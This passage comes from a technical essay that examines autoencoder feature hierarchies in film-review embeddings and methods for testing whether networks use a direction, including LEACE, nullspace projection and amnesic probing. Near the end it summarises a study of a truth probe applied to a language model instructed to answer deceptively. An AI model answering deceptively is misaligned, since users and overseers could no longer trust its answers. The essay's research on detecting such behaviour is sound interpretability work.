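| 3 | 50 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

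All the hidden layers scored lower on genres than the 0.36 that Alshaikh and colleagues got with random directions in their own film embedding. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but it suggests that these clusters helped little.

Most of the loss occurred in the first autoencoder, which is as wide as its input, so a lack of dimensions can't explain it. The score then rose from 0.27 to 0.32 in the second layer, even though that layer is computed entirely from the first and so can't contain more information about genre than the first does. The trees must have measured something besides information, such as how well the chosen clusters happened to match the genres.

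The trees' settings may also have contributed to the drop in genre accuracy from 0.91 at the input to 0.64 in the first layer. If a genre covers 10% of the films, a tree that finds 70% of them but also picks 36% of the other films has an accuracy of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.28, close to the first layer's averages. Trees produce this many false positives when they are set to give rare classes extra weight. The input's accuracy of 0.91 and F1 of 0.43 match the best result Ager found for the same clustering method in earlier experiments, where he tuned the settings. If he tuned them less thoroughly for the hidden layers, the table exaggerates how much those layers lost.

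The deeper layers seem to have preserved age ratings best, and these may depend on broad properties such as violence. This is only weak evidence that the deeper layers kept broad properties, because F1 favours common classes, just as it favours common words.

### From "zombie" to "society"

Ager found the clusters meaningful despite the low tree scores. The clusters with the highest kappa were "gore", "jokes" and "horror" in the first layer, and "society", "emotional" and "stupid" in the fourth. The words listed with "gore" also changed, from "zombie" and "zombies" to "budget" and "effects". He interprets this as a shift from zombie films to low-budget horror in general.

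He also trained a stack without noise. Its fourth layer still started with "horror", but he notes that it had no clusters like "society" or "relationship". However, a cluster labelled "relationships" appears in the first layer of both stacks, so neither noise nor depth was needed to produce it. Some clusters in the fourth layer of the denoising stack, such as "waste, concept, plain" and "army, disc, studio", are hard to see as abstractions of anything.

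The neighbours of "gore" may have changed simply because the space had fewer dimensions. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.07 in 200 dimensions and ±0.2 in 25. With 12,000 directions and only 25 centres, a cluster would also have about 480 words on average, compared with 60 in the first layer. A word like "budget" could easily end up in the same cluster as "gore" because no other centre was closer.

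To test his impression, Ager measured how often the leading words of the clusters occur in the reviews:

| Layer | Short list for centres | Clusters | Mean frequency of first word | Mean frequency of first five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 400 | 200 | 23,298 | 13,352 |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 29,984 | 18,982 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 37,277 | 27,724 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 41,952 | 35,446 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 36,489 | 34,705 |

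These figures must count every occurrence of a word, because they are larger than the number of films. Ager wanted to show that later features apply to more films, but a word can be frequent because a few films' reviews use it constantly. He would have needed to count the films whose reviews contain each word.

He attributes the drop in the last layer to noise, which makes the choice of words more random. The small number of clusters could also explain it. The average over 25 words fell by 5,463, which is about 137,000 occurrences in total, so replacing one very common word could account for most of the drop.

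### Why the best-separated words became more common

The short list is shorter in deeper layers, so it keeps only words very near the top of the ranking. If those words tend to be more common than the words just below them, the mean frequency would rise even if the ranking stayed the same. But this can't explain the increase from the input to the first layer, because both of those lists have 400 words. In that step, the mean frequency rose by 29% for the first word and by 42% for the first five words.

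Kappa offers another explanation that doesn't depend on the layer's width. When a classifier separates films less sharply, the kappa of rare words falls further than that of common ones. Suppose a classifier picks 99% of the films that have a word and 1% of those that lack it. In a worse layer, it picks 80% and 20%:

| Share of films with the word | Kappa with 99% and 1% | Kappa with 80% and 20% |
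|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Both words lost the same amount of separation, but the rare word's score fell to about a quarter of its original value and the common word's to about three fifths. The rare word's score fell further because false positives far outnumber its few positive films. A layer that reduced the separation of every feature equally would therefore move common words up the list.

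This fits Ager's finding that kappa scores were lower in deeper layers. "Society" may have moved up the list without becoming easier to separate than it was in the input, because the scores for words like "zombie" fell more.

A simple control would be to add random noise to the input embedding until its average kappa matched the first layer's, then select and cluster the words in the same way. If the frequency of the selected words rose as much as it did in the first layer, there would be no reason to credit the autoencoder with abstraction. Another check would be to rank the words by AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common a word is.

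The same controls would be useful for other reports of hierarchies in text autoencoders. *Visualizing Stacked Autoencoder Language Learning* (Barron and Whitehead, 2016) presents a way to visualise a deep autoencoder's hidden layers and the semantic hierarchies among their features. Such a visualisation can suggest that one feature is broader than another, but it can't show whether training caused that difference.

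### Which directions a narrow layer keeps

Apart from any effect of the scoring, a narrow layer should lose some features before others. This is clearest in a linear autoencoder, which has no tanh. Its squared error is lowest when the hidden layer keeps the leading PCA directions, those along which the data vary most, as Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) recall in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

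Suppose films differ in only two uncorrelated features, how serious they are, with a variance of 9, and how much they involve zombies, with a variance of 1. The autoencoder has one hidden node, which records a film's position along a direction at an angle θ to the seriousness axis. The decoder places the film back on that line, so the average squared error is the variance that the line misses:

error = 10 − (9 cos² θ + sin² θ)

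The error is 1 if the node records only seriousness, 9 if it records only zombies, and 5 if it uses a line halfway between the two. The best node therefore records only seriousness. Two equally serious films get the same activation even if only one is full of zombies, and no later layer can distinguish them.

Rare properties tend to have low variance. If we code a property as 1 for the films that have it and 0 for the others, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of films that have it. The variance is 0.25 if half the films have the property and about 0.05 if one in twenty does. An embedding doesn't code properties so simply, but a property that affects few films usually adds little to the total variance. A narrowing stack should therefore keep widespread properties longest, as Ager found.

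On this account, seriousness was already a feature of the input, with the same values, and the hidden layer only lost the feature that competed with it, so the stack doesn't build seriousness out of anything more specific.

### What the noise does in a layer that isn't narrow

The first autoencoder has room for every direction, so the argument about narrow layers doesn't apply to it. Noise can have a similar effect, though. Suppose a linear autoencoder receives a feature with variance v plus noise with variance s, and multiplies the sum by w to restore the clean value. The average squared error is

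(1 − w)² v + w² s

and it is lowest when w = v / (v + s). Ager's noise has a variance of 0.6², or 0.36. With this noise, the autoencoder multiplies seriousness by 0.96 and zombies by 0.74. A feature with a variance of only 0.04 would be multiplied by 0.1.

A flat boundary can still separate the films after a coordinate is shrunk, as the "listinfo" example showed. But if the encoder shrinks the coordinate, the feature varies less in the hidden layer. The next autoencoder then adds the same amount of noise to a weaker signal, and when the layers start to narrow, that feature is among the first to be lost.

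How much this mattered depends on the scale of the coordinates. MDS placed the films so that the distances between them match their dissimilarities, which are at most 1. The average squared distance between two films is twice the total variance, so the variances of the 200 coordinates can add up to only about 0.5, or 0.0025 each on average. Unless Ager enlarged the coordinates, the noise was about 12 times their typical spread, and the best linear autoencoder would have shrunk an average coordinate to less than 1% of its size. Only the few directions with the most variance would have kept much of their size, which could explain why the tree scores fell so sharply in the first layer.

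If he instead rescaled every coordinate to a variance of 1, the best factor for all of them would have been 0.74. Noise would then have given no advantage to broad features, and the rise in word frequency in the first layer would need another explanation, such as kappa's bias.

This analysis is exact only for linear networks. For small sums, tanh changes very little (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997), so the linear analysis is a reasonable approximation. For large sums, tanh can make a graded feature nearly binary. A tanh decoder can also fit a curve through the data, while a linear decoder can only fit a straight line, so the best single node may carry some information about both features. Finally, the formulas describe the lowest possible error, which Ager's training may not have reached.

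### Changing the angles without losing information

An autoencoder can also reshape a space without losing anything. Jain, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *A Mechanism for Producing Aligned Latent Spaces with Autoencoders*, studied linear autoencoders whose hidden layer is as wide as the input. Along each principal direction of the data, the encoder multiplies positions by some number b and the decoder multiplies them by 1/b, so the reconstruction is perfect for any b. Jain and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of starting weights, training ends at

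b² = c/2 + √(1 + c²/4), where c = b₀² − a₀²

Here b₀ and a₀ are the multipliers of the encoder and decoder at the start of training. If the decoder starts at 0 and the encoder starts at 3 along one direction and 1 along another, the encoder ends at 3.02 and 1.27 respectively, which stretches the hidden layer along the first direction. If the encoder and decoder start with equal multipliers, b ends at 1 along every direction and nothing is stretched. The stretching depends on how training starts, so Jain and colleagues derived the encoder's starting weights from the data to stretch the hidden layer along the strongest directions.

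Stretching changes which directions look similar. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if we triple the first coordinate they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), only 37 degrees apart. This can be useful when two directions ought to match. In GloVe word vectors, for example, the step from "man" to "woman" should resemble the step from "king" to "queen". Jain and colleagues measured the average cosine between such pairs of steps and the accuracy of completing analogies:

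| Word vectors | Average cosine | Analogy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.417 | 0.338 |
| Linear autoencoder, mild stretching | 0.512 | 0.382 |
| Linear autoencoder, strong stretching | 0.656 | 0.322 |
| Leaky ReLU autoencoder | 0.509 | 0.370 |

Strong stretching aligned the steps best but made the analogies slightly less accurate than in the original vectors. One likely reason is that stretching also brings unrelated directions closer together. In a stack of autoencoders, two words can therefore fall into the same cluster because the layer was stretched, even though no new concept connects them.

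Stretching a coordinate could move the directions in Ager's clusters closer together or further apart. The example above applies to a difference of means, but he used classifier weights. Without a penalty, the weight on a coordinate shrinks when that coordinate is stretched. Tripling the first coordinate would turn the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), which widens the angle between them from 90 to 143 degrees. With a penalty, the result lies between these two cases.

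The strongest directions in GloVe are closely related to how common a word is. This doesn't directly explain why Ager's deeper layers favoured common words, because the points in his embedding are films, not words. The closest counterpart would be a strong direction for how much review text a film has, and he didn't look for one.

The proofs also don't cover tanh, noise or layers narrower than the input, which make up most of what distinguishes his stack. For nonlinear networks, Jain and colleagues cover only a ReLU autoencoder trained on two opposite points.

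### Why the nodes themselves need not mean anything

Reconstruction doesn't determine the axes of the hidden layer either. Rolínek and colleagues imagine a network that represents faces with three coordinates for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. If we rotate this space, the first coordinate might become 0.75 × angle + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length. A decoder that first undoes the rotation reconstructs the faces just as well, but none of the new coordinates has a simple meaning.

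A rotation like this doesn't affect Ager's procedure. The direction for "scary" rotates with the film vectors, so every dot product and every ranking stays the same.

In variational autoencoders (VAEs), by contrast, training favours particular axes. A VAE's encoder gives each input a mean position and an amount of noise for each coordinate. The decoder reconstructs the input from a random point near the mean. Less noise makes reconstruction easier, but the loss includes a penalty for reducing it. In the usual design, the noise is independent across coordinates, and Rolínek and colleagues traced the preferred axes to this independence.

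Suppose, for example, that the hidden layer has one coordinate for each of the two film features, seriousness and zombies, and that each is scaled to a variance of 1. The decoder has to multiply seriousness by 3 and zombies by 1 to restore their variances of 9 and 1. If the noise has variance s₁ in the seriousness coordinate and s₂ in the zombies coordinate, it adds an average squared error of 9s₁ + s₂. For a given penalty, the product of s₁ and s₂ is fixed. If that product is 0.01, the lowest possible error is 0.6, which occurs when seriousness has much less noise (s₁ = 0.033) than zombies (s₂ = 0.3).

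If the hidden layer is rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate carries half of both features, so the error from the noise becomes 5s₁ + 5s₂. The lowest value is now 1.0, because both coordinates are equally sensitive to noise. The unrotated version has the lower loss, so training tends towards it. If the two features had the same variance, every rotation would be equally good.

Rolínek and colleagues proved a general version for nonlinear decoders, though only for one part of the loss and only for small changes around each input. They checked it by letting the noise in different coordinates be correlated, which removes the preference for particular axes. They scored how well each coordinate matched one known factor, from 0 to 1:

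| Network | dSprites images | Artificial data, linear |
|---|---|---|
| VAE with a weighted penalty | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| The same, with correlated noise | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 0.71 |

The control supports their explanation, since changing only the form of the noise removed most of the advantage on dSprites. Even on dSprites, the best score was only 0.33.

Ager's noise doesn't have this effect because he added it to the input with the same strength in every coordinate, so it favors no rotation. A VAE trained on the film embedding might have more orderly axes, but they would follow variance rather than meaning. Such axes mix features whose directions aren't perpendicular, as in the earlier example with fright and romance.

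### Rules from one layer to the next

Ager used JRip, an implementation of the rule-learning algorithm RIPPER, to describe how features in one layer relate to those in the next. RIPPER adds conditions to a rule one at a time to exclude negative examples, then removes conditions that don't help on held-out examples. It then drops the examples the rule covers and learns another rule from the rest.

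For each cluster in a layer, the positive examples are the films that rank highest on it, for instance the top 2%. The conditions use each film's percentile on the clusters of the previous layer. One rule for "gore" in the third layer is

IF Scares AND Blood AND NOT Funniest THEN Gore

Under the full rule, a film counts as gory in the third layer if, in the second layer, it is in the top 6% for "scares" and the top 8% for "blood" but not in the top 22% for "funniest". The rule covers 391 films, 61 of them wrongly, so its precision is 84%. The 330 correct films are more than 2% of the 15,000 films in the 2016 paper, so the cut-off for "gore" must have been looser than the 2% in the example. We can't calculate recall without the exact cut-off.

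"Scares" and "blood" overlap heavily. If they were unrelated, about 72 of the 15,000 films would meet both conditions, but at least 391 do. The condition about "funniest" plausibly removes horror comedies.

This rule is easy to understand, but Ager picked his examples from a much larger set. He showed only rules that were accurate, covered at least 200 films and seemed interesting to him. The 2016 paper doesn't test the rules on films that JRip hadn't seen.

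Other rules are less clear than their labels suggest. The best-known example is "IF Emotions AND Journey THEN Adventure", which links the third layer to the fourth. Ager gives rules for both conditions in terms of the second layer:

| Feature in the third layer | Conditions in the second layer |
|---|---|
| Emotions | Emotions, Actions |
| Journey | Emotions, Emotion, Impact |

None of these conditions clearly refers to travel or danger. Reviewers may have written "journey" about a character's emotional development, in which case "adventure" in the fourth layer is mostly a label for emotionally moving films. If so, recommendations based on the rule, as Ager suggests, could mislead people. Someone told "you liked this emotional journey, so try this adventure film" might expect travel and danger but get a family drama.

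Two of the other rules have the same conditions, "emotions" and "compelling" in the second layer, but one predicts "beautifully" in the third layer and the other predicts "emotional". The two third-layer clusters therefore share many of their highest-ranked films, and may hardly differ despite their different names.

Ager also noticed that rules between later layers had fewer conditions. One rule for "relationships" in the second layer has six, while most of his examples for the later layers have two or three. He connects this with the layers' smaller size. JRip had only 50 clusters to choose from when predicting the fourth layer, compared with 200 when predicting the second, so the rules could be shorter even if the concepts were no simpler.

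### What a rule between rankings leaves open

According to the thesis, the rules "can clarify the nature of the transformations" that the network learned. Ager and colleagues were more careful in the 2016 paper, where they wrote that the rules are "not intended to explain how the network functions". They wanted the rules to describe relationships between properties of films.

The paper's position is easier to defend, because a rule can be accurate even if the network doesn't compute the feature that way. Suppose the second layer has a coordinate g for gore, which the third layer copies. In the second layer, the direction for "scares" gives g plus the film's suspense, and the direction for "blood" gives g plus the number of fights. Films that rank high for both will usually have a high g, so JRip may well find the rule above. But the network only copied g. It never combined scares with blood,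 and suspense and fights had no influence on its result.

The rule might not depend on having two layers. JRip could learn rules for "gore" in the second layer from the other clusters in that layer. If those rules were similar, the original rule would reflect the tendency of gory films to be frightening and bloody, which is true regardless of layer.

To find out how the third layer computes "gore", we can use the network's weights directly. If x is a film's position in the second layer and d is the direction for "gore" in the third, the score is

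s = d · h, with h = tanh(Wx + b)

A small change in x changes the score in proportion to its dot product with

Wᵀ [(1 − h²) ∘ d]

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. In the example, this vector would point along g alone, revealing that suspense and fights play no part. Because of tanh, the vector differs from film to film, so we would have to calculate it for many films. Unlike JRip's rules, it wouldn't depend on which properties happen to occur together in the collection.

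## Testing whether a network uses a direction

A direction can rank films perfectly by some property even if that property has no effect on the network's predictions. To test for an effect, we have to change the activations along the direction and see whether the output changes.

Suppose the last hidden layer of a ReLU network has two nodes, and a film has the activation (2, 1). The output node for horror has the weights (1, 1), so the film's logit, which is the sum that the sigmoid turns into a probability, is 3. "Gore" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and mailing-list text has the direction (1, −1). We remove each feature in turn by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along its direction:

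| Feature removed | New activation | Logit | Probability of horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Gore | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Mailing-list text | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0.95 |

Removing the mailing-list direction would leave every film's logit unchanged, even if that direction separated the films with such text perfectly from the others.

The general rule for a last hidden layer is simple. If we move an activation by a step t along a direction d, the logit of a class with the output weights w changes by

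t × (d · w)

For gore, d · w is 1.4 and removing the feature means a step of −2 along d, so the logit falls by 2.8. For mailing-list text, d · w is 0, so removing the feature doesn't change the logit.

Ager took his directions from the last hidden layers of his classifiers, so he could have used this rule without further training, but his chapter on neural networks reports no such test. With 100 nodes and only 23 film genres, the last hidden layer of his word-input network has at least 77 perpendicular directions with no effect on any genre. The embedding-input network, in which "listinfo" stayed easy to separate after training, would have been the most interesting case. If the dot products of the "listinfo" direction with all 23 sets of output weights had been close to 0, compared with those of "horror" or of random directions, the network would have kept a property that it didn't use.

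The test also requires the direction in which activations change with the feature, which can differ from a classifier's weights. In the earlier example with fright and age, the classifier's direction for fright was (1, −1), but a more frightening film of the same age differed only along (1, 0). The dot product with the output weights (1, 1) is 0 for the first direction and 1 for the second, so testing the classifier's direction would wrongly suggest that fright doesn't affect the output. Ager's directions are classifier weights, so he would have needed to convert them first or use the difference of means.

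### Concept sensitivity in earlier layers

In an earlier layer, the effect of a step depends on where the input is, because the layers that follow are nonlinear. Kim and colleagues therefore measure the effect separately for each input. Once they have fitted a concept vector v and scaled it to length 1, they calculate

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

Here x is the input's activation in the chosen layer, and h is the logit of a class as a function of that activation. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit changes with each coordinate, so S is how fast the logit changes as the activation moves in the concept's direction. The concept's score for a class is the share of that class's inputs for which S is positive.

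Suppose the logit for horror is 4 × ReLU(a) − 6 × ReLU(a − 1), where a is a film's position along the gore direction. More gore raises the logit until a reaches 1 and lowers it after that. Four horror films at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 have sensitivities of 4, 4, 4 and −2. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75.

The score uses only the sign of the dot product between the gradient and the vector, not its size. In the last hidden layer, the gradient consists of the output weights, so it is the same for every input. A vector therefore scores 1 if its dot product with those weights is positive, even if that product is only 0.001. For Ager's networks, the dot product itself would have been more informative.

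Kim and colleagues discard a concept unless a t-test shows that its average score over their repeated fits differs from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogleNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test, while "striped" passed. With 500 fits, however, even a very small effect can pass, so the size of the score matters as well as the test result. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 would count as significant.

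Kim and colleagues checked the scores against a separate measure of what networks use. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They tested each network on pictures without captions, which it could classify only if it had learned to use the picture. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and the picture had a higher score than the caption. For cucumbers, both accuracy on the uncaptioned pictures and the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable.

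The scores also helped explain why a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. Kim and colleagues found that a type of aneurysm typical of higher grades had a fairly high score for grade 1. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. When a tanh node's activation is close to 1, the derivative through that node is almost 0, even though removing whatever made the node's sum so large could change the prediction completely. Removing the whole feature avoids this problem.

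### Removing what a linear classifier can read

Subtracting one direction often isn't enough, because a second linear classifier may still find the feature along another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, which repeats the removal:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Subtract the part of every activation that lies along the classifier's weights, so that this classifier can no longer tell the inputs apart.
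3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

The four films from the fright and age example show what can go wrong. The table gives their positions after one round of this procedure and after two other ways of removing fright:

| Film | Original position | Classifier's direction removed | Difference of means removed | LEACE |
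|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening, old | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| Frightening, recent | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) | (−1.5, −2) |
| Calm, old | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| Calm, recent | (−2, −2) | (−2, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1.5, −2) |

After one round, all four films lie on a single line, and a new classifier can still get three of them right. A second round removes that line too and puts every film at (0, 0), which erases age as well as fright.

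Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), takes one step and leaves age intact. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares this method with 35 rounds of nullspace projection for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. For convex losses such as cross-entropy, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average position. A linear classifier's average loss on the real documents is at least as high as it would be if every document sat at its group's average. If those averages are the same, the classifier would give every document the same output, which is no better than a constant guess.

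Many changes make the averages equal, and the method called LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For a yes-or-no property, it can be written as

x′ = x − [w · (x − m) / (w · h)] h

where m is the average of all the activations, h is the difference of means, and w is h multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. LEACE thus measures the feature with a classifier's weights but removes it along the direction in which the groups differ. In the example, w points along (1, −1) and h is (1, 0). Frightening and calm films of the same age end up in the same place. The mean squared change is 0.25, compared with 4.5 for simply removing the difference of means.

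*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a direction can still rank two groups better than chance when their averages are equal. Suppose four frightening films score 1, 1, 1 and −3 on some direction, and four calm films all score 0. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen frightening film still outranks a calm one 75% of the time. Anyone who erases a direction used for ranking, like Ager's, should therefore check the AUROC as well as a classifier's loss.

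### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to test which grammatical properties BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, uses in its predictions. They took each word's vector from the last layer, removed one property, and passed the result to the output layer, which predicts the word. Here the input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

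Removing many directions can do damage whatever they represent. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. These are the results for four of the six properties they tested:

| Property | Accuracy of a linear classifier (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
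| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

A linear classifier could identify the start of a phrase well from BERT's vectors, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. This is good evidence that the output layer depends on something closely linked to parts of speech. In a version of the experiment that hid the word from BERT, accuracy fell by 66 points for determiners such as "the" and by 9 for nouns. Predictions changed from words like "and" and "of" to words like "rotate" and "say".

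The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues count these relations as important because accuracy fell by 87 points when the directions encoding them were removed. But the procedure removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions lowered accuracy by 82 points. The choice of directions can therefore account for only about 5 points of the fall.

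Across the six properties, the linear classifier's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that removal did. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the case of phrase starts shows that later layers may not use a property even when a linear classifier can read it accurately.

Even that case applies only to the last layer. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts from that layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3. Removing this information had the largest effects in the fifth and seventh of BERT's twelve layers. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries mainly in its middle layers and very little in the last.

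### When removing a feature takes others with it

Removing a feature can make it look important when the network uses only something correlated with it. In the earlier example of a hidden layer whose single node marks horror films, the films with the word "basement" have a higher average activation than the others. LEACE has to make the two averages equal, and with one node it can do so only by giving every film the same activation. The network then can't recognise horror, and we might conclude that it relied on the word "basement".

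A wider layer reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Once films with and without "basement" have the same average activation in the last hidden layer, they must also have the same average logit for horror. If their average logits differed before, erasing the word has to change some predictions, whether or not the network responds to basements as such.

Elazar and colleagues addressed this with a second control, in which they removed a property, supplied its correct value for each word as an extra input, and retrained the output layer. With parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97%, so the extra input was enough to make up for the loss. With grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 74%, which suggests that the removal had destroyed other information too. The control can't show that only the intended property was removed, because the retrained layer may learn to use the extra input in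 place of other lost information.

For Ager's networks, comparing films within one genre would help. If removing the "gore" component changed the ranking of horror films by logit more than removing a random component of the same size did, the effect couldn't come only from the difference between horror and other genres.

### Activations that no input produces

In the first example, removing gore moved the film to (0.8, −0.6), a position no film could have in a ReLU layer because ReLU outputs are never negative. The output node still computes a logit for it, but the network was not trained on such activations. In a deeper network, later layers may respond to the unusual activation rather than to the missing feature.

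Repeated projection makes this worse. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection shortens the activation vector, which approaches zero as the number of projections increases. Removing random directions controls for the number of directions removed but not necessarily for how much each removal shortens the vector, because a direction that carries a real feature may have more variance than a random one. A fairer control would change the vector by the same amount.

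Another precaution is to replace an activation with one the network produced for a different input. Each part of the patched activation then has a normal value, though there may be no input that would produce the combination.

### Information that a linear test misses

A property can also survive an attempt to remove it, in a form that linear classifiers can't detect. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of nullspace projection to GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network with one hidden layer still got 85.0% right.

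In the exclusive-or example, the property is true at two opposite corners of a square and false at the other two. If the four corners are equally common, both groups have the same average, the centre of the square, so LEACE changes nothing. A network with another hidden layer could still compute the property exactly.

EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns that a variant of the method that uses the true labels during removal can even add information of this kind. Suppose all films have whole-number scores, and the frightening ones score 0.3 higher on average. Subtracting 0.3 from each frightening film's score makes the averages equal, but the decimals now reveal which films are frightening.

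How much this matters depends on the layer. The output nodes of Ager's classifiers only take weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so they can't use an exclusive-or. After removal from an earlier layer, the information may still reach the output. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, linear classifiers on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If predictions don't change after removal, the network may not need the property, or it may have recovered it.

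### Readability compared with causal effect

Two recent experiments measured both how well a feature can be read from a network's activations and how much those activations affect its output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image classifier, a vision transformer, to count black shapes. The network has an activation vector for each patch of the image and another, the class token, that collects information about the whole image. Huang and Chang copied single vectors from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed to match the first image.

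Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images on one trained network. In the middle layers, a linear classifier could read the total count only poorly from the patch of a shape. Yet copying that patch from an image with two shapes into an image with one could change the prediction from 1 to 2, even though the same shape was already there. In the final layers, a classifier could read the count from such patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect. This is expected at the very end of the network, because these networks usually base the prediction on the class token alone. The result for the middle layers is more surprising, because it means that a patch can affect the predicted count even when a linear classifier reads the count from it poorly.

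Even perfect classifier accuracy doesn't show which layer matters. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), linear classifiers reached 100% accuracy in all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, but changes along the direction under study had their largest effect in layer 5.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a single direction into parts. They applied a published probe for truth to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". The possible parts were the 16,384 units of a sparse autoencoder, which they ranked once by the dot product of each unit's direction with the probe's weights, and once by how strongly a small change in the unit affected the model's preference for "True" over "False".

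Only 12 units were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would produce less than one. Tiwari and colleagues then removed equal-sized groups of units. Removing units high in both rankings changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing units that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random units changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removal hadn't simply broken it, though its activations may still have been abnormal. Nearly all the changes went from "True" to "False", and the answers did not become more accurate.

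The shared units had a larger effect partly because Tiwari and colleagues chose them for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the units on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The ranking for the probe also ignored how active each unit was, and removing a unit that is rarely active can't have much effect. When they took activity into account by choosing the 16 units that contributed most to the probe's score, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 units whose directions best matched the probe's weights.
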